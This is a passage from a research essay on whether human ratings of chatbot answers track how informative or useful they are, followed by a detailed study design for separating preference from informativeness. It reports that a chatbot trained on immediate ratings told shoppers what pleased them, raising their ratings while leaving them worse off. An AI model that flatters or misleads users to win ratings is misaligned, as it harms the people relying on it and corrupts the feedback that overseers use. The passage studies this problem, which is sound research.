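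Liang and colleagues also tested two chatbots from their simulated shop on 200 people. One chatbot was trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after the outcome.

Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and saw a list of products whose features were hidden. They could ask the chatbot about the required feature and the price, then buy something or leave. They then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

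The researchers gave each visit a utility score. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $500 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one was $400 scored 0.8.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
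| Rating straight away | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A ranking based on the immediate ratings would have put the worse chatbot slightly ahead, even though its customers would, on average, have been better off buying nothing.

Immediate ratings correlated significantly with utility for the second chatbot (p = 0.0005) but not for the first (p = 0.47). With 100 people per chatbot, those p-values correspond to correlations of about 0.34 and 0.07. Both groups used the same scale for the same kind of task, so how accurately ratings measure utility seems to depend on what people are rating.

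Honesty probably explains the difference. If a chatbot tells the truth, customers who hear that a product has the feature they need are pleased and buy something suitable, while those who hear that nothing fits are less pleased and gain nothing. Their ratings therefore partly reflect how well they did. If a chatbot gives everyone good news, everyone is pleased, and the ratings no longer distinguish the customers it helped from those it misled. A developer could therefore find that ratings match results reasonably well, but lose that match by training a chatbot on the ratings.

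The experiment used only ten shopping scenarios, with replies written in advance, so the 100 ratings of each chatbot are less independent than they look and the p-values are probably too low. The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 is much clearer than the difference between the two correlations, which is only borderline significant.

### Success, ease and knowledge

One objection to all this evidence is that people can succeed at a task without being well informed. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, people gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time, and their accuracy nearly matched the model's. A better model would have raised their scores even if they had understood nothing. The same objection applies to *The RealHumanEval* (2024), in which 243 programmers worked with AI help. Measures of their preferences were related to how helpful they thought the AI was, but not necessarily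 to how well they performed. These results concern productivity and provide little evidence about what the programmers learned.

Studies of learning avoid this problem, and some find a similar gap. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared an ordinary AI assistant with three versions designed to make people think. Among 85 participants, the ordinary assistant left people feeling they understood the material well, although they had learned the least. Guided hints produced the largest gains. A feeling of understanding probably influences how people rate an answer, though it isn't itself a rating.

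People sometimes learn from AI answers they find helpful. In *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025), learners found AI feedback helpful, and those who chose to use it showed small learning gains after the researchers adjusted for differences between users and non-users.

Immediate ratings may also measure something valuable that these tests miss. Eleftheriou and colleagues found that people judged their own understanding most accurately when they had to work through explanations from the viewpoint of their future selves, but this took more mental effort. Someone who only wants to get a job done may reasonably prefer the easier assistant. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that training only for results could be paternalistic.

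This defence works well for ease, because the person rating an answer already knows how easy it was to read. It works less well for reassurance, which is valuable only if justified. The shoppers could have kept their first rating because the chatbot had been pleasant and clear, but they lowered it by more than a point on average.

The narrow range of tasks is a more serious limitation. To score results, researchers need questions with known answers, so they chose maths, trivia, medical summaries and invented purchases. People also ask chatbots for advice, ideas and drafts, where there may be no right answer. Most of these experiments also made it hard to check an answer before rating it. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can paste it in and see whether it works before they vote, so their rating is likely to be a much better guide to whether the answer helped.

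## How to design a study that separates preference from informativeness

Most experiments so far either changed a text and asked people what they preferred, or tested what people had learned from texts that differed in many ways at once. Researchers could combine the two by writing answers that differ in known ways, then measuring both preference and learning. The study described here varies the number of relevant facts, the length of the answer, and hedging. Every fact is true and every answer is a single plain paragraph, so accuracy and layout can't explain the results.

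### Eight versions of each answer

Each of the three features has two levels, and the team writes every combination, which makes eight versions per question. Longer answers ordinarily tend to contain more facts, but in this design half of the long versions have few facts and half have many, so length does not predict how many facts a version contains.

The table shows four of the eight versions for the library question.

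| Version | Text | Words | Needed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few facts, short | On Saturday the library opens at ten, so you can go in from that time. Membership is free, which means you will not have to pay anything. | 27 | 2 |
| Many facts, short | On Saturday the library opens at ten, but the registration desk closes at noon. Membership is free, and you will need to bring photo identification with you. | 27 | 4 |
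| Many facts, long | Here is the answer to the question that you asked a moment ago. On Saturday the library opens at ten, but the registration desk closes at noon. Membership is free, and you will need to bring photo identification with you. You can keep this answer and read it again later if you want to. | 54 | 4 |
| Many facts, short, hedged | On Saturday the library probably opens at ten, but the registration desk closes at noon. Membership should be free, and you will need to bring photo identification. | 27 | 4 |

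A real study would need longer answers, for example with four or eight facts in 100 or 200 words.

For each question, two people who know the subject first list the facts a typical asker would need, with a source for each, and a few members of the intended audience suggest anything missing. The team then locks the list so that nobody can change it after seeing the ratings, and writes one quiz question per fact. The team chooses at random which facts to omit from the sparse versions, because writers choosing for themselves would probably drop the least important ones.

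The long versions add the same padding to sparse and full texts. It would be a poor choice to pad with thanks and good wishes, which also make an answer warmer, or to repeat the question, since one group of raters has to judge the answers without seeing the question. The hedges apply only to facts that appear in all eight versions, so full answers don't contain more hedges than sparse ones.

Fitting many facts into few words is the hardest part. In the earlier experiment with increasingly dense news summaries, raters may have disliked the cramped prose rather than the extra facts. To avoid this, the team should first write the short version with many facts, in natural sentences, and use its length as the limit for all the short versions. The short version with few facts will then need some padding, as it would in any design that keeps length equal, so the study measures the effect of replacing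 padding with facts. If the team also wants to know whether people prefer two bare facts to four, it can add a ten-word version with no padding.

### Checking that nothing else changed

People who don't know the study's purpose should compare every text with the locked list to confirm that it contains the intended facts and no others. Crowdworkers can do this fairly reliably. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, crowdworkers in the summary study by Liu and colleagues scored 0.75 when they matched single facts, but only 0.22 to 0.35 when they rated whole summaries.

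A program can check that the texts are similar in length. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), which compared versions of research abstracts, kept only candidates of 90 to 110 words. A few people should also rate each text for fluency, warmth and apparent confidence. The team sets the largest acceptable difference in ratings in advance, perhaps a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and rewrites any set of texts that exceeds it. A small check can easily miss a real difference, so finding no statistically significant one isn't enough to show that the texts match.

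If a language model helps with the writing, every version should go through the same number of rewrites, for the same reason researchers use double rewriting. A single odd draft could still distort the results for one question. Yang and colleagues reduced this risk by generating 50 drafts for every legal task and quality level, but using many questions gives a study much the same protection.

### Five groups of people

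| Measure | What people see | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | The question and two versions | Choose the better answer |
| Rated informativeness | The question and two versions | Choose the answer that gives more of the information the asker needs |
| Preference without the question | Two versions | Choose the better text |
| Fact matching | One version and the locked list | Mark the facts it contains |
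| Quiz gain | The question and one version | Take the quiz before and after reading |

The third measure adapts the no-article condition from the study of news summaries. People who can't see the question can't be sure which facts the asker needed.

Comparing two answers can reveal an omission that a rater would miss when reading one alone. For example, someone who sees only the sparse library answer won't learn about the noon deadline. Some people in the first two groups should therefore score single answers. If facts affect the side-by-side choices much more than the single scores, the raters probably want the facts but don't notice when they are missing.

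Each person should belong to only one group. Someone who has just taken the quiz knows what a good answer should contain, and someone who has just called an answer excellent may hesitate to call it uninformative. The second problem is a halo effect, in which a general impression influences specific judgements. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) found signs of it in crowdworkers who rated several qualities at once, whose scores for those qualities bunched together. Hosking and colleagues suggest that precise instructions, examples and training would partly help, but separate groups prevent a person's answers on one task from influencing their answers on another.

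*RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) had crowdworkers rate short computer-written texts for naturalness, informativeness and overall quality, either all in one task or in separate tasks. On a six-point scale, the correlation between naturalness and quality was 0.54 in the joint task and −0.01 in separate tasks. This difference probably overstates the benefit of separation, because workers who rated naturalness separately were also not shown the data the text was supposed to express, and they agreed with each other so little (0.12) that their ratings could hardly have correlated strongly with any other rating.

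Separating the tasks did not lower the correlation between informativeness and quality. With the rating method Novikova and colleagues preferred, it was 0.55 in the joint task and 0.74 in separate ones. They think this is because people saw the source data for both. So separating the tasks doesn't automatically weaken the correlation, and a strong correlation that remains afterwards is more likely to be real.

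The texts in that study came from a competition described in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019). The competition's organisers also collected separate ratings of naturalness and quality. They left out informativeness because the example texts sometimes omitted details from the data, which made it unclear what a good text had to include. Fixing a list of required details before the ratings begin avoids this problem.

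Each participant would see about 20 questions, each once, so nobody would have to read every text. In *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), each participant likewise rated 20 items from a larger pool and did not compare the two answers to a prompt.

### The correlation matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, pointed out that every test combines a trait, which is what it is meant to measure, with a method of measuring it. Two tests can therefore agree because they measure the same trait or because they use the same method. To find out which, researchers need at least two traits and two methods, and a table of all the correlations. Three requirements matter most here:

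- Different methods of measuring one trait should agree well.
- They should agree better than measures that share neither trait nor method.
- They should also agree better than measures of different traits that share a method.

The study's two traits are informativeness and preference. One method is to ask people for their judgement. The other is to check a list of facts against either the text (fact matching) or the reader's memory (quiz gain). The team averages the results for each text on each measure, subtracts the average for the question the text answers, and correlates the results across texts.

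The numbers in both tables are invented. Those in parentheses are the reliabilities of the averages. In the first table, rated informativeness passes.

| Pass | Preference | Preference, no question | Rated informativeness | Fact matching | Quiz gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | (0.80) | | | | |
| Preference, no question | 0.55 | (0.75) | | | |
| Rated informativeness | 0.52 | 0.31 | (0.80) | | |
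| Fact matching | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.76 | (0.95) | |
| Quiz gain | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.71 | (0.65) |

In the second, it fails.

| Failure | Preference | Preference, no question | Rated informativeness | Fact matching | Quiz gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | (0.80) | | | | |
| Preference, no question | 0.70 | (0.75) | | | |
| Rated informativeness | 0.71 | 0.66 | (0.80) | | |
| Fact matching | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.19 | (0.95) | |
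| Quiz gain | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.71 | (0.65) |

In the first table, rated informativeness agrees better with fact matching (0.76) and quiz gain (0.60) than with preference (0.52). In the second table, rated informativeness correlates at 0.71 with preference and hardly at all with fact matching, so people asked to rate informativeness mostly rated how much they liked the answers.

The gap between 0.60 and 0.52 looks small because the quiz is less reliable than the ratings. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) raises the same problem for scores of computer-written text. Correcting for unreliability with the earlier formula for short tests raises the figures to 0.83 and 0.65. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recommends a more thorough correction, which uses several indicators of each measure to estimate the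 correlations without measurement error, then tests each of Campbell and Fiske's requirements statistically.

The preference column shows whether preference tracks informativeness, which is a separate question. Preference has a correlation of 0.48 with fact matching in the first table and 0.14 in the second. If people strongly preferred informative answers, the correlation could be as high as 0.75. Rated informativeness might then be hard to tell apart from preference and fail the test for a harmless reason, which is that people like informative answers. A high correlation between the two ratings is therefore ambiguous until the team looks at the fact-matching and quiz results.

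The matrix is incomplete by Campbell and Fiske's standard because the study measures preference only through people's judgement. The team could fill the gap by recording behaviour, such as which answer people choose to save. The correlations also depend on the texts. Making the sparse versions even sparser would probably raise every correlation with facts, so the team can't use these figures to describe ordinary chatbot answers.

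Real failures are common. In one of Campbell and Fiske's examples, schoolchildren rated their classmates' characters and also took a word-association test of the same traits. Ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with the courtesy test. This was partly because the test's reliability was 0.28, so even a perfect match between the underlying traits would have produced a correlation of only about 0.48.

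The news-summary ratings that Liu and colleagues collected look much like the second table. The two general ratings agreed closely with each other. The two measures based on reference summaries also agreed fairly well (0.76), but hardly at all with the general ratings. The length penalty explains part of that gap, so the team should not build such a penalty into its measure of facts.

If the study covers several subjects, the team can repeat the comparisons in each and report how many pass. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) did this for personality traits with 360 tests. The correlation between methods was positive in 99% of the tests, but only 68% met all three requirements.

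### What each explanation predicts

The statistical model for the choices extends the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(first version chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + F × facts + L × length + H × hedging))

"Facts" is 1 if only the first version has many facts, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if they have the same number. Length and hedging are coded the same way. F, L and H are the weights the team wants to estimate, and b is any advantage from being shown first. A weight of 0.20 means that, ignoring b, people choose the version with more of that feature 55% of the time. The full model also lets the weights vary between people and between questions, and includes interactions, such as facts mattering less in a long text. The team can analyse quiz gains with an ordinary regression on the same three features.

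The next table gives the expected choice under each explanation if it were the only influence on raters.

| If raters only | Many facts or few, same length | Long or short, same facts | Hedged or plain | Short with many facts, or long with few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward needed facts | Many | No preference | Plain, slightly | Short with many |
| Treat length as a sign of information | No preference | Long | No preference | Long with few |
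| Want a quick read | No preference | Short | No preference | Short with many |
| Reward confidence | No preference | No preference | Plain | No preference |
| Reward caution | No preference | No preference | Hedged | No preference |

Several influences will probably affect people's choices at once, and the weights show their relative strength. If F is 0.40 and L is 0.20, people choose the fuller of two equally long answers 60% of the time and the longer of two equally full ones 55% of the time. Between a short, full answer and a long, sparse one, they choose the short one 55% of the time, because the preference for length partly offsets the preference for fullness.

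Raters' dislike of hedging is harder to interpret. All the facts in these texts are certain, so a hedge only removes information. Raters who want information should therefore mildly dislike hedges, but so should raters who like confidence. To tell these motives apart, the researchers could add questions on which good sources disagree and show raters those sources first. Raters who want accurate information should then prefer the hedged answer, while those who like confidence should still prefer the unhedged one.

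The table also can't separate a preference for needed facts from a preference for facts of any kind. An extra version could replace the padding with true but unneeded facts, such as the year the library was built. If people like it as much as the version with four needed facts, they are rewarding semantic richness rather than informativeness. The group that doesn't see the question offers a second check. If the usual raters care about relevance, facts should affect their ratings more than that group's.

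Quiz gains help explain the effect of length. If readers learn less from the long versions, the padding probably hid some facts, and preferring the short versions is consistent with wanting information. If they learn more, the long versions were more informative than the fact list implies, perhaps because the extra words gave readers time to absorb the facts.

### How many people the study needs

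Suppose the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a preference if people choose the longer version 55% of the time, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of independent judgements is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The 0.25 is the variance of a choice between two equally likely options, and 0.05 is the difference between 55% and 50%.

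Judgements of the same two texts aren't independent, because everyone responds to the same wording. If five people judge each pair and their choices correlate at 0.1, the required number of judgements rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.1, or 1.4, to about 1,100, spread over 220 pairs of texts.

Each question supplies four pairs that differ only in length, one for each combination of facts and hedging, so 55 questions would produce 220 pairs. But those four pairs share a subject and many of their sentences. If choices about different pairs from one question correlate at 0.05, the factor becomes 1 + 4 × 0.1 + 15 × 0.05, or 2.15, and the team needs about 1,700 judgements from 85 questions. For the same reason, *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) advises researchers to calculate uncertainty by resampling whole tasks instead of single sentences.

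With 85 questions, the team must write 680 texts. Testing all three features takes 5,100 choices, and comparing the short, full version with the long, sparse one takes another 425. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid crowdworkers $1 per comparison, so the preference group would cost about $5,500 before fees. They let each person make at most three comparisons per feature, which limits the influence of unusual tastes but would require more than 1,800 people here. If each person made 20 choices, 280 people would be enough. The team should then check that no individual has a large effect on the result. Yang and colleagues did this by removing one lawyer at a time, and their main figure of 66.9% stayed between 66.1% and 67.5%.

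The quiz is the most expensive part. One reader's gain depends heavily on the reader, so it is a poor measure of the text. If its reliability is 0.15, averaging ten readers raises the reliability to about 0.64, close to the figure in the two matrices. Ten readers for each of 680 texts makes 6,800 readings, or 850 people reading eight texts each. A team with less money could run the quiz on only the unhedged versions, which would halve the number of readings.

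Liu and colleagues note that recent human evaluations of summaries typically used 50 to 100 items. In their own data, a study with 100 items had only about a 20% chance of detecting a small difference between two systems, and a study with 500 items had about a 50% chance.

Even the larger study would miss very slight preferences. Detecting a 51% choice rate takes about 19,600 independent judgements, 25 times as many as detecting a 55% rate. The study would also have little power to detect interactions. Detecting that the effect of length is five points larger in sparse answers than in full ones would take four times as many judgements as detecting the effect of length alone.

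### Choices that could change the result

Lay raters are the right choice for learning what votes on a public website measure, because most visitors don't know the answers to their own questions. Experts can notice a missing fact without help, so adding a group of them would show how much the lay ratings suffer from ignorance rather than a lack of interest in facts. If experts reward facts much more than lay raters do, training and checking tools might improve ordinary ratings; otherwise, the cause is something other than ignorance. But experts also ask different questions, so the facts they consider necessary may not suit a beginner.

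Time pressure probably makes raters rely more on length. In the study by Yang and colleagues, lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes to choose between two documents and 4.7 minutes to score one against a checklist. The researchers suspect that the lawyers chose faster partly because they took shortcuts, such as favouring the longer document. A new study could test the effect of time pressure by giving a random half of its raters 30 seconds per choice and the others unlimited time. If length affects choices only under the time limit, ratings from hurried website visitors and from paid annotators measure somewhat different things.

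The more readers already know, the less an answer can teach them. If they already know half of the facts, an answer with eight facts teaches them four and an answer with four teaches them two, so the difference between the answers shrinks from four facts to two. The team should try out the quiz on other people first and drop questions that most of them can already answer. A quiz before reading can change how people read, so a random half of the quiz group should skip the first quiz.

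Someone who asks when the library opens on Saturday needs only one fact, so an answer with eight facts can't be more informative for that person. Questions like this don't fit the eight-version design, but a small separate set of them would be a useful test. People who want only what they asked for should choose the bare answer, while those who reward richness or length should choose a fuller one.

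If facts have no effect on preference, the result would still be hard to interpret, because raters may not have noticed the omissions, may not have cared, or may have wanted facts that weren't on the list. To help distinguish these explanations, the team can show raters the locked list after they choose and let them choose again, much as shoppers in an earlier experiment rated a chatbot again once they knew the outcome. Raters who switch to the fuller answer probably cared about the facts but hadn't noticed they were missing. Some may switch only because they think the researchers expect it, so a control group should see a list that doesn't favour either answer.

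If facts affect ratings just as much when raters can't see the question, raters may like any content, or they may have guessed the question from the text. The team should ask these raters what they think the question was and separately analyse the ratings from those who guessed wrong.

The texts are also artificial. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their rewrites may not reflect the full range of natural wording, and the texts in this study may not either. A chatbot that writes long answers rarely adds 27 words of pure padding. The study would show what each feature does on its own, but developers would still need to examine ordinary answers to find out how often those features occur and in what combinations.

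### A cheaper version for existing ratings

A team that already has thousands of ratings can answer part of the question without writing any texts. It can find pairs of answers to the same prompt that are almost equal in length but differ in the number of needed facts, then count how often people chose the answer with more of those facts. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used this method to study hedging. It kept only pairs whose word counts differed by at most 15% and found 1.48 times as many hedges in the preferred answers as in the rejected ones. The ratings came from GPT-4V, a language model, so the result does not show what people prefer.

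Matching by length avoids the problem with regression in the earlier measurement-error example, because length can explain little of the preference when both answers are about equally long. Errors in counting the facts still weaken the result. If the count is wrong about which answer has more facts in a fifth of pairs, a true preference of 55% will look like 53%, and the team will need about 2,200 pairs instead of 780. The team therefore has to choose between automatic fact lists for many pairs and human-edited lists for fewer. At about an hour per question, editing lists for 780 questions would take one person roughly five months of full-time work.

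The team should not reveal which answer won to the people or programs that list the facts. It should also write its analysis plan before looking at the results, because existing data make it easy to try many definitions of a fact and keep the one that gives the desired result. Chen and colleagues wrote a dated plan before they modelled the PRISM ratings, though they didn't register it publicly, and they labelled later analyses as exploratory. They also compared answers only within a conversation and accounted for each person giving many ratings, which would suit this version of the study too.

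The most useful addition is a new group of raters who judge the old answers without seeing the question. Five judgements on each of 220 pairs, at $1 per judgement, would cost about $1,100, and a second new group that sees the question would cost the same. If the group that sees the question agrees with the original votes 68% of the time and the group that doesn't see it agrees 66% of the time, seeing the question made little difference, and the votes probably depended mostly on how the answers looked. If agreement without the question is close to 50%, the original voters were responding to something that only a person who knew the question could judge, which might be relevance to the question or the number of needed facts. The fact lists for the same pairs can help to tell these two apart.

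Matching answers by length leaves other differences uncontrolled. The answer with more facts may come from a better model that also writes more clearly, and people may have chosen it for its clarity. Comparing two answers from the same model reduces this problem, but such answers often contain nearly the same facts, so fewer pairs will differ enough in their facts to be usable.
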